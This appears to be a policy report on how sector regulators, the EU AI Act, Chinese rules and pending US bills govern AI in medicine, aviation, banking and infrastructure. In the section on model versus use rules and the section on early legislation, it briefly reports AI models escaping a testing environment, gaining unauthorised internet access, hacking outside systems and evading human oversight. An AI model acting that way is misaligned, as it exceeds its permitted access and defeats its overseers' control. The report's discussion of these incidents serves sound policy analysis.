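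The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses of learned AI and to rely on existing rules where it can. It also wants engineers to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the aircraft. Committees of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process for certifying machine learning. The FAA and EASA could recognise this process as they did the software standard DO-178C.

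A manufacturer could use an imperfect neural network by having conventional software compare the network's camera-based estimate of the runway's position with the satellite navigation system's, and ignore the network's estimate if the two disagree. If the network gave a dangerous estimate once in 10,000 flight hours and the check missed one in 100,000 of those, a dangerous estimate would get through once in a billion flight hours. As with the solver that checks a grid adviser, this holds only if a single problem, such as fog or a faulty map, cannot make both fail. The arrangement also gives the AI little authority, because the conventional software can always override it.

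### Finance: supervision after the fact

Bank supervisors approve some models in advance, such as those that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. For most other models, the bank manages the risk and supervisors examine how well it does so.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said they expected banks to keep a list of their models and to have people who did not build a model check it before use and regularly afterwards. These checkers ask whether the design makes sense, whether the model still works as conditions change and whether its predictions came true. They also need enough authority to stop the use of a model that a profitable department wants to keep.

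The last question is easy to answer for a model that predicts loan defaults. If it predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank can see that it underestimated defaults. A language model that answers complaints makes no such prediction. The bank could ask experienced staff to grade a sample of its answers, but it would first have to decide what counts as a serious error. If the bank bought the model, the staff who check it probably can't examine its training data.

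British and American supervisors have handled this difference in opposite ways. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applied new model-risk principles from May 2024. Its definition of a model includes methods with non-numerical output, so it can cover chatbots. In April 2026 American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance and left generative AI and AI agents out of the new version, saying both were new and changing quickly. American banks still have a general duty to operate safely, and examiners can criticise reckless use of AI. But banks and examiners have no agreed list of what to check for generative AI and agents, the type of AI that is spreading fastest.

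The American approach has some merit, because rules designed for credit models could have made banks produce a lot of paperwork about chatbots without improving safety. But the regulatory gap becomes harder to defend as banks give agents more authority, because by then the agents will already be part of banks' routine operations.

A second difficulty is that many banks rely on the same few technology companies. A 1962 law lets American supervisors examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Britain created a similar power in 2023 over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to companies the Treasury designates. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none.

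The committee accused the authorities of taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. It asked them to stress-test for an AI-related market shock and wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The FCA had said it did not plan special rules for AI because its existing ones already cover the results firms must achieve for customers. That leaves firms free to choose their methods, though a small lender may struggle to work out what the FCA would accept. Parliament had already granted a power for use in British finance, but no one had decided to use it.

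### Infrastructure: plenty of guidance, few obligations

Power and water companies have more advice on AI than they can easily use. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners issued some of the most practical, a voluntary guide to AI in industrial control systems. They advise operators to learn how AI can fail, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, make someone responsible for the system and keep a way to override it. They advise against relying on language models for safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system, instead of giving the AI a standing connection into the network, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no easy route to the equipment.

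NIST, the US standards agency, is developing a "profile" for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in an April concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile will help operators choose safety practices and tell suppliers what they need. It is meant to cover fail-safe operation, testing, resistance to attack and *graceful degradation*, in which a failing system loses functions gradually and warns its operators. One suggested tool is an AI bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, which could help a utility find out whether the software it buys contains AI.

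The concept note gives examples of what a trustworthy system might include, but no error rates or pass marks. Some are ambitious, such as "verifiable performance guarantees" for a system that keeps a process stable, which few AI products could offer today. Another example, a robot with a conventional fail-safe controller, would be easier to achieve.

The profile was still at an early stage in the autumn. In its *Concept Note*, NIST invited operators of every kind to join a group that would comment on the work. As of its 30 September 2026 update, NIST's overview of its AI activities, *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, listed a testing framework open for public comment but no draft of the infrastructure profile. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the president had ordered agencies to use the day before.) Even a finished profile would be voluntary, like its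 parent document, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST is also revising.

Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity that covers, among other things, power grids that use AI to balance loads. In September NIST released a draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), about the computers that run physical equipment, and took comments until 30 November. The changes NIST highlighted include more material on water systems and network monitoring, but nothing on AI. A careful power company might therefore consult at least five documents from two agencies, some of them unfinished.

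### Why small operators struggle

In June 2024 CSET brought together officials, researchers and representatives of five infrastructure sectors to discuss this problem. Participants already found the guidance overlapping and hard to prioritize. A water company that serves a few thousand people usually cannot pay staff to work out which practices matter most, the way a large bank can.

The cost per customer explains much of the difference. A specialist paid $150,000 a year would cost a utility with a million customers 15 cents per customer, and one with 3,000 customers $50 per customer. The smaller utility also has to compete with banks and technology companies to hire anyone.

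Small operators have technical disadvantages too. Their equipment is often old or custom-built and may produce little digital data, so they can't easily test an AI product on their own records. A supplier's results from a modern plant may not apply to their plants. They also rarely help write standards, so the standards may require staff and money they don't have.

Even larger organisations were unsure who should be responsible for AI risk. One participant called it a "hot potato" that executives passed to one another. CSET also noted that utilities are used to rules that they either meet or break, whereas an AI system has some probability of being wrong. Pass-or-fail requirements, such as the monthly shift without AI, would suit utilities better.

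CSET recommended more sharing of staff and expertise, and the electricity industry already has a programme in which companies help one another after cyberattacks. If one large utility tested an adviser and published the results, fifty small ones could start from its work, though they would still have to check situations specific to their own networks.

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed CISA to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could include the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order also set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. These measures should help small operators defend against attackers, but the order does not help them judge whether an AI system is safe to put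 in a control room.

The same order states that its section on advanced models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. It does not change agencies' existing legal powers, so the FDA can still reject a device that contains one of those models.

### The August 2026 order on the power grid

The United States can impose binding requirements on infrastructure quickly when a president wants to. On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the high-voltage grid. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) mentions AI only as one reason the country needs more electricity, but it covers the equipment through which AI would control a grid.

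The order lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign-made equipment if the equipment, or a critical part of it, comes from a company under the control or jurisdiction of certain foreign governments. The deal must also pose an undue risk of sabotage, a catastrophic risk to infrastructure or an unacceptable risk to national security. Industrial control systems and protective relays count as equipment, and the secretary can also consider their software, updates and remote connections. An AI program inside a foreign controller could therefore be a reason to block the sale.

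The secretary may also tell utilities to monitor, isolate or remove equipment they installed before the order. Before requiring isolation or removal, the secretary has to consider whether the grid would stay reliable and whether secure replacements exist. The secretary can also allow utilities to comply in stages. These provisions reflect how much harder it is to remove a technology than to refuse it at the start. Any rules needed to carry out the order are due by 24 December 2026.

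The order is a limited safeguard against bad AI because its first condition concerns who made the equipment. It would not cover an American controller that fails in every heat wave. The order is more useful as evidence of the government's power over utilities. If the government can make utilities disconnect a suspect controller, it could probably also make them test an AI system, although a president might need Congress to pass a law if no foreign threat were involved.

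### A supervised trial in Utah

A regulator that doesn't know enough to approve or refuse a product can allow a limited trial. In a *regulatory sandbox*, it relaxes a particular rule for a company that accepts conditions and supervision. The FCA opened one for financial firms in 2016, and other countries copied it.

Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals is a regulatory sandbox for medical AI. A 2024 law created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to suspend certain rules while a company tests its product. Under Doctronic's agreement with the office, the company's chatbot may renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them. The trial excluded injections and drugs that people often misuse, such as strong painkillers. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the chatbot could renew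 them alone.

These limits are sensible, since a renewal is less risky than a new prescription and the chatbot can refer a difficult case to a doctor. But while 250 checks could expose a chatbot that often makes mistakes, they are too few to show that serious mistakes are rare. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the result would support only an error rate below about 1.2% for that class.

Doctronic's evidence from before the trial has similar limits. The company reported that its AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 2%. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is also a different task from noticing that a patient should no longer take an old medicine.

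A more informative study would compare patients who use the chatbot with similar patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions. Researchers could count harmful drug interactions and hospital visits over several months. They could also count patients who ran out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, since the main argument for the chatbot is that slow renewals also do harm. The rate at which a reviewing doctor agrees with the chatbot does not measure these outcomes, and it is even less informative if the doctor sees only the information the chatbot collected.

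The FCA runs its own sandbox, so the people who judge the trials know the industry and can change its rules afterwards. In Utah, an AI office made the agreement rather than the medical licensing board. This probably let the state move faster, but it gave up some of the expertise that makes a sector regulator useful.

### Slow regulators and fast companies

The usual objection to relying on sector regulators is that they lack staff and take too long, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The FDA took more than five years to finish its guidance on change control plans, and American bank supervisors kept their 2011 guidance on models for fifteen years. In 2025 the US health department set out to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA.

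How much the delay matters depends on who has to wait for whom.

| Where a company uses AI | Advance approval of the AI | If the regulator is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Usually required | Patients wait for the device |
| Aircraft systems | Required | Manufacturers wait |
| Banking | Mostly not required | Banks go ahead |
| Water supply | Not required | Water companies go ahead |

In medicine and aviation, where companies need approval, a slow regulator may deprive people of a useful product, but it does not let an untested one through. In banking and water, when regulators are slow, AI spreads before anyone has set conditions. The complaint about slowness is therefore a reason to speed up reviews in the first two sectors and to settle a few basic rules early in the others.

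Defenders of sector regulators reply that these agencies understand their industries and can already refuse or withdraw permission. California's motor vehicle department used this power in 2023. On 2 October, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. The department did not need to understand Cruise's neural networks to do this, because it had issued the permits and could suspend them.

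Regulators' knowledge of their sector is a less dependable advantage. Boeing's 737 MAX had conventional software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. If a regulator as experienced as the FAA could miss this problem in conventional software, a smaller agency could easily miss a similar one in a neural network.

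Regulators can partly make up for what they don't know by making the company prove its case and by keeping permission easy to withdraw. The same approach could work in sectors that don't require advance approval, if lawmakers applied it narrowly. A water company might use AI freely for forecasts and maintenance, but need permission before letting it open valves or change chemical doses without an operator's approval. A small regulator could handle those applications more easily than a review of every AI tool in the industry. It would still need engineers who can tell a good test from a bad one, but several states could share them if each could not afford its own.

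## General AI laws: rules for uses and rules for models

A law that covers every industry can apply to a water company or a bank whose regulator does not approve AI in advance. Some of these laws list the uses of AI that could do serious harm and set duties for the companies that supply or operate AI for those uses. Others set duties for the developers of general-purpose models, however customers use those models.

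Suppose a hospital uses a program built on a language model to decide which emergency patients to see first. A rule for uses would require the program's supplier to test it for that job and make sure nurses can override it. A rule for models would require the language model's developer, who might never hear of the hospital, to check, for example, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

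The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for both uses and models, but it began as a law about uses. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU scrambled to change the Act to deal with generative models.

### Which uses count as high-risk

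A system can be high-risk under the Act because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, as in a medical device or a lift, and EU law requires an outside assessment of that kind of product. For aircraft, cars and trains, the EU works the Act's requirements into existing safety laws instead.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is on a list. The examples in the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list also includes emergency triage. For water, gas, heating and electricity, the list covers only AI that serves as a safety component, so whether it covers a particular system depends largely on what "safety component" means.

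In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of "safety component". An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines its purpose. A system meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance has no safety function.

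Rules for uses can be hard to apply. The provider of a program that adjusts a town's water pumps to save electricity could call it an efficiency tool. But if a mistake could leave a hospital without water, the program might still qualify as high-risk because its failure would endanger people. The provider makes the first judgement, and a regulator may not review it until something goes wrong.

A system with a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts documents before a person reads them. The provider has to write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask.

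Several of the dangers in earlier sections are missing from the list. The Act exempts military and national security uses. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that trades shares or sends a bank's payments. Lawmakers were at least as concerned with individual rights as with catastrophes, and an unfair credit score can ruin someone without threatening the financial system.

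General-purpose chatbots fit this design poorly because the Act classifies a system by the use its provider intends. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis does not make it a medical device. But if a hospital turns the same chatbot into a triage tool, the Act treats the hospital as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

### What a provider has to do

The table applies the main duties to the triage program.

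| Duty | What it might mean for the triage program |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider works out how the program could harm patients, reduces those risks and keeps reviewing them |
| Data quality | The training records include children, old people and rare emergencies |
| Technical documents | A regulator can see how the program works and how the provider tested it |
| Logs | The program automatically records each ranking of patients |
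| Instructions | The hospital learns how accurate the program is and which patients it handles badly |
| Human oversight | Nurses can ignore or stop the program, and know that people tend to trust such programs too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | The program copes with faulty data and resists attacks |

For nearly all the listed uses, providers check their own compliance. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Operators have duties as well. The hospital would have to follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the system and keep the logs. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

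The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. This makes sense in a law that covers both triage and exam marking, but providers can't tell from it how accurate a system must be. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The Commission asks Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them and then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a published standard, regulators presume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. A provider may use another method but has to show that it works, much as aircraft makers can depart from DO-178C if they persuade the FAA.

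In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. The committees missed that deadline by a wide margin. They had started a year before legislators finished the Act, so they were working from a text that could still change. They also needed agreement among experts and national bodies across Europe, and had to write tests for qualities, such as robustness and effective human oversight, that engineers were still learning to measure. The Act also protects fundamental rights, which product standards had seldom dealt with.

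### How the duties were postponed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called for a delay to the duties for listed uses. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text the following June. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
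|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as triage and water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reasons for the delay were that the standards and other guidance were late and that many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the duties. Starting on time would therefore have cost companies more than the EU thought justified. Under the new dates, the duties for listed uses will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission published its first draft.

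The Commission had wanted the duties to start a set period after the standards were ready, and no later than these dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so slow progress on standards does not by itself extend the delay. But the original dates were fixed too, so companies may reasonably wonder whether the new ones will hold.

The 16-month delay increases the number of systems that can avoid the Act's duties. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. For instance, a supplier that sells its pump program to one private water company in November 2027 could sell it to fifty more in 2028. Under the 2024 Act, however, systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

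The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design. Most products built on language models may lose the exemption fairly soon, because their makers update them often. The rule also gives providers a reason to delay improvements. The FDA's change control plans avoid this by letting companies make agreed improvements without a new review.

The EU postponed all the duties together, but it could have delayed only some of them. An inspector can check whether a triage program keeps logs, or whether a nurse can switch it off, without a European standard. The duties on logging and human oversight could therefore have started in August 2026, while those on accuracy and robustness waited. Companies would have had to prepare twice, which costs more, but hospitals that adopted AI in the meantime would have had some protection.

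The July amendment also moved the Act closer to regulation by sector. It took AI in machinery out of the Act's main system. The Commission must write similar requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where other product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, so that companies need not meet the same requirement twice.

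The Act's rules for general-purpose models have had a smoother start. They took effect in August 2025, as planned, and the code of practice that explains to developers how to comply was only about two months late. All developers must document their general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission had far fewer companies to deal with, and several of the largest already published their own safety policies. The rules are also less demanding, because developers can assess their own models and don't have to show that they work in any particular hospital.

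### China's rules on synthetic media

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also acted early. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for using AI to make or alter content such as pictures, speech and text. Providers had to tell users when content was synthetic and label it.

Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, called this a striking case of rules quickly becoming obsolete. Hardly anyone outside China's regulatory and academic circles used the term "deep synthesis", and the rules were not enough for a technology that large numbers of people had suddenly started using. In 2023 the regulator adopted new rules on "generative AI", which took effect that August.

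The 2022 rules remained more useful than this account suggests. Their definition already covered programs that answer questions in writing, and the 2023 rules kept the duty to label images and video, referring to the 2022 rules for how to do it. The 2023 rules mainly added duties that officials had not thought urgent before chatbots became popular, including more detailed requirements on where developers get their training data.

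China replaced its approach in less than nine months because one agency could write new rules without passing a law. The EU needed eight months to pass an amendment that mostly changed dates and definitions. The Chinese method is faster, but it gives companies less warning of rule changes and citizens little say in them.

Early legislation ran into different problems in China and the EU. China's regulator wrote rules for a technology, and people soon used that technology in ways the rules hardly addressed. The EU listed uses, such as triage, that ChatGPT did not change, so its list has lasted fairly well. However, it set a date for compliance before anyone had agreed on how to demonstrate it. Legislators can probably choose the uses and the basic duties early if they leave the technical tests to a body that can update them, but they should be much more careful about promising that those tests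 will be ready by a certain date.

### Three bills in the US Congress

The United States has no general law on high-risk uses of AI. Its legislators have focused on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California went first with SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad.

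In December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
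|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Central requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
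| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had Republican and Democratic sponsors and would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's new version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first one, has not formally joined it.

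Supporters of the original bill liked its use of outside testers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wanted independent verifiers to compete with one another and be accountable for real-world results. Competition could lower costs and encourage better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers unless the government checks all verifiers and can disqualify bad ones.

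Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice, which is largely voluntary, into law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump in September on the safety of frontier models. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

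The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for certain unintended actions by their models. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI that does AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties and describes the federal rules as a minimum that states could add to.

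The government's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, a month before the EU's duties for AI in regulated products. Hashim considered this delay the bill's biggest problem. But the EU's experience shows the risk of imposing duties before the tests and staff are in place. It might be better to begin with reporting and access for evaluators, then add the safety standards as they become ready.

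All three bills face political obstacles. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats will control Congress from January, which makes a vote more likely, but the president can veto any bill that passes.

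Even if one of these bills became law, it might change little for a hospital or power company. The bills mostly concern what a model could do if someone misused it or it escaped its developer's control. A model could pass every test for those risks and still give a power company poor advice during a storm in Texas.

### Who would evaluate the models

Each bill depends on people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Egan and colleagues argued in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, November 2025) that the US government had too few of them. A handful of companies held most of the expertise, and the government was trying to catch up. The companies shared information voluntarily, but Egan and colleagues expected them to share less as the disadvantages of openness grew. Companies also lack the government's knowledge of national security and have weak commercial reasons to manage risks to the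 whole country.

They proposed building three kinds of capacity: knowing what new models can do, which they called situational awareness; changing policy quickly; and having a practised response to accidents. For the first, they wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, to lead the government's work on AI risks and to have enough money to do it. They also wanted a law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. For the other two, officials would plan for particular scenarios and rehearse them with companies.

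The same capacity would limit what a licensing law could achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that a check before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. An agency that cannot keep up must either hold back models it has not examined or let them through.

The Institute for Security and Technology also asked who should do the testing. A market of private assessors would have to start from nothing. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

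The government could plausibly examine every frontier model itself, but not every use. If five companies each released six models a year and a team of eight needed a month to test each one, three such teams could test all 30. These numbers are invented, but even ten times as many staff would be a small agency. Testing every use would be a much larger job. The FDA's list alone has more than 1,600 AI devices, and each bank or power company has its own equipment and customers.

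But a small agency would depend heavily on a few people, and an AI company could hire them away just as they become good at the work.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or the use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for governing AI at the point of use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly, and they expected change to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples was a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but the program missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at a large hospital.

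The main safety argument for regulating uses is that a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. A request for a persuasive email might come from a salesperson or from someone trying to steal passwords, and the email could be identical. If the developer makes the model refuse both, honest users lose a useful tool and criminals can turn to another model. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the theft because they can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

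Narayanan and Kapoor therefore preferred resilience, meaning many separate defences that still work after one fails. They opposed restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, arguing that this would concentrate power and that the failure of a single company or model could then affect everyone. For hospitals and power grids, their approach favours the sector regulators described in the previous section and familiar protections such as limited access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

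One reply is that operators cannot do this work alone. A bank may depend on a model from one of a few suppliers without knowing how the supplier trained it or when its settings last changed. The bank can test the model on its own customers' complaints, but it has little chance of finding a rare fault that an attacker could trigger with the right words. The developer can look for such a fault once and fix it for every customer. If a thousand banks each searched for it, most would do it badly and they would repeat one another's work.

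The most direct evidence against relying on rules at the point of use came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated testing environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into outside systems. No bank or hospital had deployed the models, so no operator could have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was an ordinary security failure where the models were running, and that better isolation would have prevented it. But the law would then have to set duties for developers, because they were running the models.

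In high-risk domains, rules for uses and rules for models fit together better than the argument suggests. In the triage example, only the hospital can find out whether nurses trust the program too much, but it needs the model's developer to tell it whether an update changed how the model reads medical notes. The EU Act connects the two approaches by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. A similar requirement would help American hospitals and utilities more than testing whether models can help make biological weapons, though it would not help prevent terrorism.

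### Laws for dangers that have not appeared

Some critics think legislators began with the wrong dangers. In December 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reviewed two years of campaigns for frontier AI laws. ChatGPT had drawn politicians' attention before the most dangerous abilities existed, so campaigners asked for laws about models that could help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could deceive their users and escape.

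Leicht accepted that these risks were real but thought the timing of the push for strict rules had done damage. To justify such rules, campaigners had to describe alarming futures. Their caveats got lost, and some decision-makers overestimated how urgent the danger from AI-made pathogens was. When later evidence pointed to limited risk from current models, the campaigners lost credibility. The rules would also have imposed paperwork immediately, while any benefits would have been years away and invisible. California's SB 1047 failed under these conditions, and its opponents were then organised and ready to fight the next bill.

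Leicht thought campaigners should have put more effort into institutions such as the AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. These institutions attracted much less opposition, and their advice would matter when the risks became concrete. The American institute's history partly supports this view. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it, but the institute continued under a new name, CAISI, and now has a central role in the SAFE AI Act.

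Advocates of binding rules reply that the dangers have now appeared. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits, because voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Trump officials had also changed their minds, after months of dismissing such risks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

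Both sides can claim some support from these events. Leicht expected smaller harms to raise awareness before the worst ones arrived, and they did. But Leicht admitted that this argument weakens if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. The warnings came in time to change the debate, but no federal law has followed, and the strongest bill would not take effect for another year and a half.

A broader objection comes from supporters of *permissionless innovation*, a principle that the policy analyst Adam Thierer set out in a 2014 book of that name. They hold that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will result. In their view, most problems can be solved as they arise, through lawsuits, existing consumer protection law, competition and people's ability to adapt. They argue that a government that plans for every worst case will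 also prevent many beneficial innovations, and that this loss is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom a delayed device would have saved.

Critics of AI regulation point to the Clinton administration's 1997 decision to let private companies take the lead in online commerce, which American firms went on to dominate. They also argue that approval systems protect large companies, which can afford the lawyers, from small ones with better ideas. Vice President JD Vance similarly warned in February 2025 that too much regulation "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. Neuillé, who favours closer government involvement, conceded that the nearly 700 AI bills American state legislators introduced in 2024 left developers uncertain without necessarily making anyone safer.

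In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Schiff drew the opposite lesson from the same industry. He argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had since failed to repair the damage. If he is right, putting off a problem can mean never solving it, because companies and their users settle into habits that no legislator wants to disturb.

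Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation has an exception for harms that are probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A faulty AI controller on a power grid could meet most of these conditions, but few people could show beforehand that a disaster was probable. If regulators had to show that, they could not act on a 2% chance of a blackout lasting weeks, though most people would want precautions against one. For high-risk domains, it makes more sense to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. By that test, the case for permissionless innovation is good for a program that drafts a hospital's letters but poor for one that controls its oxygen supply.

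## Purchasing, liability, insurance and incident reporting

Supporters of permissionless innovation expect lawsuits and competition to correct much of what goes wrong with a new technology. Customers and insurers can also refuse to deal with a careless supplier, and companies can inspect one another. These measures need no new regulator, so they could affect an American bank or water company even if Congress passes none of its AI bills.

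### The government as a customer

A buyer can set conditions that regulators have no power to impose, because a supplier that dislikes the conditions can sell to someone else. The Pentagon has used its buying power to remove a supplier's restrictions, while civilian agencies have orders to add safeguards through their purchasing.

In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. The first sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a "principal basis" for certain decisions or actions, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*. Agencies must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it for harm, train staff, provide a fail-safe and give people a way to appeal. They had 365 days to comply and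 must disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must also "safely discontinue" AI that does not meet the minimum practices, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies passed on 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were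 among those that had published no update.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. This may have been correct for the Energy Department's two systems, both general office assistants. But as with the EU's AI Act, the organisation that has to do the work also decides whether the rule applies. The term "principal basis" is loose enough that an agency can describe an AI system as one input among many even if its staff nearly always follow the system's advice. Completed forms also don't prove that a system is safe. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, while its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.

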